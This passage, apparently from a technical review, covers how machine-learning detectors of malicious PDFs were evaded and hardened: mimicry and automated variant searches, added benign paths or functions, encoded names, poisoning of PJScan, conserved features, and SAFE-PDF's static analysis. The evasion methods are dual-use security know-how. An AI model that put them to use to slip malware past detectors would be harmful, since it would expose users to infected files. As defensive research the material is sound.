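A second problem is that SL2013 may not have been working properly. Before any manipulation, the copy of PDFrate recognised 1,378 of the 1,384 candidate files, but SL2013 recognised only 502. Šrndić attributes this poor result to a mistake in the setup. The model had been trained on SL2013's original paths, but Xu and colleagues seem to have given it the merged paths that the later Hidost uses. Many of the model's features, including some of the signs of an attack, would then never have matched anything in a file. If so, the program attacked a faulty version of SL2013, and the real one might have been harder to evade.

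Šrndić still considered the evasion results plausible, though probably too optimistic for the attacker. The RBF version still can't be called robust, because the corrected copying test had already refuted that claim. In 2017 it was still uncertain how much work it would take to build evasive files against a correctly configured SL2013. The study provides little evidence about Hidost itself, which used merged paths and a random forest.

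### Retraining after an attack

A defender could respond by retraining the detector. The PDFrate model in the 2014 study never changed, and Šrndić and Laskov counted this among its weaknesses. Retraining had restored SL2013's performance after its bad week in October 2012.

That recovery depended on antivirus engines to label the missed files. If a new attack passes every detector, it may enter the next training set as a benign example or be left out. Smutz and Stavrou recommended retraining as the best response to changed documents but described it as reactive, because it can't ensure that the detector recognises files unlike those it has seen. Similarly, in the experiments with imitated training samples, each set of samples protected the forest only against its own kind of attack. An attacker who can still obtain scores could also repeat an automated search against the new model.

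Frequent retraining also makes a detector vulnerable, because an attacker may be able to influence the training data. Šrndić reports that Cao and Yang did this to PJScan and drastically reduced its accuracy. They then developed a way to remove the influence of chosen training files without rebuilding the whole model. The method took only 30 lines of code to add to PJScan and fully restored its original accuracy, but a defender must identify the harmful files before using it.

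### Faults of the extractor, the classifier and the features

These attacks succeeded for different reasons, so repairing one part of a detector may leave other parts vulnerable. One way to separate the causes is to ask which attacks would still work if one part were perfect.

A perfect extractor would stop Mimicus in its original form, because the text Mimicus adds isn't part of the document that a PDF reader opens. It would also find the scripts PJScan's extractor misses. But it wouldn't have stopped the page insertions in the study by Xu and colleagues, because the added pages were part of the document and a better parser would have reported them more accurately.

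The choice of classifier affects how much work an attack takes. One added path could defeat SL2013's decision tree, while its linear SVM usually required several, and many altered files still received a substantial share of "malicious" votes from PDFrate's forest. But SL2013's decision tree, linear SVM and RBF SVM all used the same 6,087 paths, and all three failed when an attacker could add enough benign ones.

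The copying test left every sign of the attack in the feature vectors, including the paths to the scripts, so a classifier could in principle have ignored the additions and classified the files as before. However, SL2013 needed the benign paths to recognise ordinary documents that contain scripts. A classifier that flagged every file with /OpenAction/JS would resist the additions, but it would also flag the toy file with its harmless greeting.

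Šrndić and Laskov consider the design of the features the fundamental problem. Machine learning can often infer a cause from its side effects, which is useful when nobody knows how to measure the cause directly. But if a designer can easily identify and compute those side effects, an attacker can too. Xu and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and call features "non-robust" if an attacker can change them without disrupting the malicious behaviour.

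## Features tied to what the malicious file must do

PDFrate's features measured side effects of an attack. After attacking PDFrate in 2014, Šrndić and Laskov suggested instead using features that represent, at least to a reasonable degree, the causes of the harm.

They gave as examples the short byte sequences that other researchers had used to find shellcode in network traffic, and the short token sequences used to find malicious JavaScript. They argued that shellcode inherently differs from ordinary traffic, and malicious scripts from benign programs. The second example is doubtful, because PJScan used token sequences and its model mostly learned patterns of ordinary code that the simple scripts in benign PDFs lacked. A statistical difference between two classes can also be a side effect rather than an inherent difference. The diagnosis may still be right. If it is, features that an attack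 can't do without should be harder to manipulate than the rest, which can be tested.

### Finding the features an attack needs

Tong and colleagues tested this idea in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They define conserved features as those "the unilateral modification of which compromises malicious functionality", meaning that changing the feature on its own breaks the attack. They applied the definition only to binary features, which usually record whether something is present in the file.

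Statistics on ordinary files can't show what an exploit needs, so the researchers experimented with working attacks. For SL2013, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They deleted the object at one structural path, rebuilt the file and opened it in a sandbox. If the sandbox still recognised malicious behaviour, the path wasn't conserved.
2. For each remaining path, they replaced the object with one from a benign PDF. If the attack still worked, they removed the path from the list.
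3. They combined the lists from all the malicious files. They dropped a path, together with any paths that depended on it, if the number of files that could do without it was at least three times the number that needed it.

The last rule is lenient. For example, a path that occurs in 40 malicious files would stay on the list if only 11 of them needed it. A conserved feature is therefore one that a fair share of the attacks needed, though some attacks work without it.

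For Hidost, Tong and colleagues applied the detector's merging rules to the SL2013 list. For PDFrate, they converted the 135 published features to 1 for present or 0 for absent, deleted the objects at the conserved paths and noted which features changed from 1 to 0.

| Detector | All features | Conserved | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | about 6,000 | 8 | /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S, /Pages |
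| Hidost | about 1,000 | 7 | the same, without /OpenAction/S |
| PDFrate, binary | 135 | 4 | count_js, count_javascript, count_page, count_box_other |

The entry count_box_other is odd, because an exploit hardly needs a page of unusual size. It is probably on the list because deleting a document's pages also deletes their page boxes.

A conserved feature isn't necessarily a good sign of malice. /Pages is conserved, for example, but practically every PDF has it. Many of the best statistical signs of malice aren't conserved, which Tong and colleagues attribute partly to attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name. When they limited a linear SVM to eight of SL2013's features, only three of those it used were conserved. The model needed 510 features before it included all the conserved ones.

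### Conserved features on their own

Tong and colleagues then trained a classifier on SL2013's eight conserved features alone. They attacked it with the search program by Xu and colleagues, which looks for working variants of a malicious file, starting from 100 files they had held back. The search failed every time. Against the full SL2013 it succeeded for 84 of the 100 files, and against a version of Hidost with an SVM for 98. (They had first repaired a fault in the program that gave SL2013 the wrong feature vectors, so 84 percent is a better estimate than the original 100.)

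The prediction therefore held against this attack, but the classifier was too inaccurate to use. At a false positive rate of 4 percent, it missed 11 percent of ordinary, unaltered attacks. A gateway that handles 100,000 benign PDFs a day would raise 4,000 false alarms. The toy file illustrates the problem, because it runs a harmless script on opening and so has /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S and /Pages. An attack that starts the same way can have exactly the same four features, and no classifier limited to the eight could tell the two files apart.

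A classifier that checked only whether the file contained any JavaScript also resisted the search. It had the same false positive rate as the eight-feature classifier and missed 14 percent of the attacks, so the eight features were only slightly better than this crude check.

Other attacks defeated the conserved features. In one test, Tong and colleagues used 376 working files made by reverse mimicry, which hides an attack inside a benign document. Some of these files stored their JavaScript at paths that weren't on SL2013's or Hidost's list, so the classifiers didn't register it. In another test, the researchers wrote important names in the coded spelling that PDF allows. Their copy of PDFrate didn't recognise these names, so the classifier based on its four conserved features missed every file. In both tests, the files still contained what the attack needed, but an attacker could keep the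 extractor from recording it.

The results for binary PDFrate show why a single test is not enough to judge a detector. This version, which records only whether each of the 135 features is present or absent, resisted the search completely, while the version with the original numbers caught only two of the 100 files. But an improved form of the Mimicus attack got some files past the binary version.

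Conserved features were more useful as a supplement to the full feature set. Tong and colleagues retrained each detector on simulated attacks that could change any feature except the conserved ones. The table gives the share of the 100 files for which the search failed:

| Detector | Original | Any feature could change | Conserved features fixed | Only the JavaScript-related ones fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
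| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 53% |
| PDFrate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing what an attack needs clearly helped both detectors that use structural paths, although the best choice of features differed between them. The retrained models ranked unaltered files well, with areas under the ROC curve of about 99.8 percent or more. However, Liu and colleagues rebuilt one such model, the SVM on Hidost's paths in their comparison of Contagio with newer files, and it raised many false alarms.

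### JavaScript as a necessary part of an attack

Nearly all the conserved features relate to starting a script, but 14 percent of the malicious files in this study attacked without JavaScript. JavaScript appeared in 4 percent of the benign files and in 3 percent of another 5,000 files found through Google searches.

Another difficulty is that the definition considers only unilateral deletion, where nothing else in the file changes. Deleting /OpenAction/JS breaks an attack that starts there, but an attacker who also adds the script to the document's list of named scripts can keep the attack working. Such an attack needs a script somewhere in the file that the PDF reader will run, and no single path represents this requirement.

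Even with a perfect extractor, telling an attack from a tax form requires some representation of what the script does.

### From names and syntax to behaviour

Lux0R, which Corona, Maiorca and colleagues presented in 2014, uses a script's references to the functions and objects of the JavaScript interface. Lux0R keeps names that PJScan replaces with a single code, so a call to a vulnerable function can count as evidence of an attack. In a disguised script, these names may appear only when the code runs, so Lux0R executes it in a simulated PDF reader. This makes Lux0R slower, and scripts can evade it by behaving differently in the simulation. An attacker can freely add harmless references, but removing one that indicates an attack is harder because it may require finding a flaw in another function.

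*JaSt*, by Fass, Krawczyk and colleagues, uses a program's syntax tree, which shows how its expressions and statements fit together. The detector visits the tree from the bottom up, sorts its elements into 19 types and measures how often each run of four types occurs. The script alert('Hello!') becomes Identifier, Literal, Expression, Statement, Program, which contains two runs of four. This encoding records more grammar than PJScan's tokens do, but it also discards names and the contents of strings, so a call to a vulnerable function with one string as its argument would look the same as alert('Hello!').

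JaSt detected 99.5 percent of malicious scripts from emails and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of benign ones, mostly from Microsoft products. It took about a quarter of a second per script, mostly for parsing. The researchers didn't test it on PDFs. The model worked only partly on web pages, where it flagged 7.2 percent of 119,125 scripts from popular sites.

JaSt was also easy to manipulate. Fass and colleagues added 100 random benign functions to each of 200 malicious scripts, and JaSt missed all 200. They point out that checking for functions the program never calls would expose the additions. That check wouldn't help if the program did call them. The result shows that the frequencies of syntax patterns are add-only features, much like PDFrate's font count. A script's syntax is part of the attack, but an attacker could change most of it without changing what the attack does.

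In *SAFE-PDF*, Jordan, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) tried to determine what a script would do without running it. Their method, abstract interpretation, analyses a program using descriptions of values instead of actual values. If a script reads a form field, the analysis records the value as "any string" and follows every branch or function call that some string could trigger. It also considers every action the user might take, such as clicking a button, and every version of the PDF reader that the script might check for.

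SAFE-PDF passes a script only if the analysis can rule out three things:

- calls to any function that isn't on a list of safe ones
- strings or arrays above a size limit, which attackers create to fill memory with shellcode
- behaviour the analysis can't determine, including any use of eval

It also flags a file if it can't extract or parse the script, or if the analysis takes more than 30 seconds. It doesn't use a feature vector, so adding fonts, metadata or benign functions can't outweigh a forbidden call. The toy file should pass, because scripts that only displayed an alert passed in the tests.

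Jordan and colleagues compared SAFE-PDF with Hidost on 9,410 malicious and 14,306 benign PDFs. Counting files that a detector couldn't process as flagged, the published figures give:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-PDF | 7 (0.07%) | 386 (2.7%) |
| Hidost | 31 (0.33%) | 220 (1.5%) |

All seven missed files contained only harmless JavaScript or code that never ran. In four of them, the script displayed a message urging the user to open a malicious attachment. These attacks worked by deceiving the user, and the scripts did nothing forbidden.

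The false alarms came mainly from broken code in benign documents (145 files) and from legitimate uses of functions that had once been vulnerable (129). New documents would probably produce more of them, because Jordan and colleagues had extended the list of safe functions step by step to cover the benign files in the test. The malicious collection must have consisted almost entirely of attacks that use scripts, since SAFE-PDF doesn't look for any others.

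The analysis took just under 4 seconds per file on average, compared with SL2013's 28 milliseconds on different hardware, but it leaves attackers far fewer options. SAFE-PDF detected all 11 versions of a malicious file that other researchers had designed to confuse parsers or resemble benign documents, while Hidost missed four. To evade SAFE-PDF, an attacker must exploit an unknown flaw in a function on the safe list, take advantage of an error in the handwritten model of the PDF reader, or hide the script from the extractor without causing an extraction error. Jordan and colleagues considered the last of these the most serious threat. They had extended their extractor until it could handle 2,952 difficult files, but this covers only the hiding places known at the time.

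### Object graphs and language models

Newer work returns to the whole document. Liu and colleagues treat a PDF like a compiled program, with objects as blocks of code and references as jumps between them. Their parser converts each object into lines that give its number, a key, the type of the value and the value itself. The toy file's action becomes

```
1-0, /OpenAction, dict, <Blank>
1-0, /OpenAction/JS, str, (alert('Hello!'))
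1-0, /OpenAction/S, name, /JavaScript
```

To limit the vocabulary, Liu and colleagues keep only the key and the type of its value, so the second line becomes the single word OpenAction/JS_str and the script's text is dropped. An exploit written directly into the action would therefore produce the same word as the greeting, while a script stored in a separate object would produce OpenAction/JS_ref. A language model turns the words of each object into a list of 512 numbers, and a neural network combines these lists along the references between objects to classify the document. The researchers call these features semantic, but the features describe how a script is attached to the document, as Hidost's paths do, though with more context.

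The method did well against reverse mimicry partly because of its encoding and partly because of the data used to train its language model. When Liu and colleagues trained the language model on the objects in Contagio, the detector caught 42 percent of the altered files. When they trained it on a larger collection, the detector caught all of them. That collection also included, without labels, the newer files they used to test the detector's accuracy, so those files were not entirely new to the improved version. The encoding mattered too, since the detector caught none of the altered files when the researchers used the raw text of the objects in the Contagio version, or ignored the references in either version.

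An attacker can still choose which objects, keys and references to include. In their other attacks, Liu and colleagues changed the graph or the numbers attached to it without producing PDF files, so it is unclear how well the detector would withstand a search for working variants like the one that evaded SL2013. The detector also needs more computation than one that uses a list of paths, because every document has to go through a special parser, a language model and a graph network.

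Features drawn from a graph of the document can still have little to do with the attack. Liu and Nicholas (2023), in *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection*, described each document by 12 properties of its object tree, such as the number of nodes and how densely they are connected. A random forest reached 99.75 percent accuracy on Contagio. The median benign file had 199 nodes and the median malicious one 21, so the model could rely largely on how little the malicious files contained. Liu and Nicholas acknowledge that inserting, deleting or altering part of the tree can defeat such a detector.

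### Counts and metadata in recent detectors

In 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that research on malicious PDFs still built mainly on PDFrate and Hidost, and that even detectors trained to resist evasion kept the old features. Papers from 2026 support this. Uddaula and colleagues report using 19 features, though their table lists 22. These include file size, page count, metadata size and the numbers of object and stream markers, most of which PDFrate or PDFiD had measured more than a decade earlier. They justify using page count by noting that malicious PDFs often have only one page, but attackers could easily add more.

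*PDFInspect* describes a larger set of 170 values, including creation and modification times, fonts, images, object streams and flags for JavaScript and launch actions. It also introduces a graph of the words on the pages, from which the program computes properties such as the number of connections. The graph adds information because PDFrate and Hidost ignore page text, but whoever makes the file also writes that text.

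The detector in *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* learns logical rules that people can read. Its dataset has a label column and 41 others, most of which are familiar counts and metadata. It reached 98.02 percent accuracy, detecting 93.0 percent of malicious files with a false positive rate of 1.1 percent. Once the features have been extracted, it takes about 11 microseconds per file on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. This speed helps explain why simple features remain popular for a first check. Neither this study nor the one by Uddaula and colleagues tested files altered to evade the detector.

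The data used for the Tsetlin model also shows how little such features can record. Removing duplicates reduced the malicious samples from 11,102 to 2,222 but the benign ones only from 13,235 to 13,149. If the duplicates were identical rows of feature values, as seems likely, four-fifths of the malicious files taught the classifier nothing new. The column for interactive forms contained only zeros. That is hard to believe for more than 24,000 real PDFs and suggests that the extractor failed to recognise any forms.
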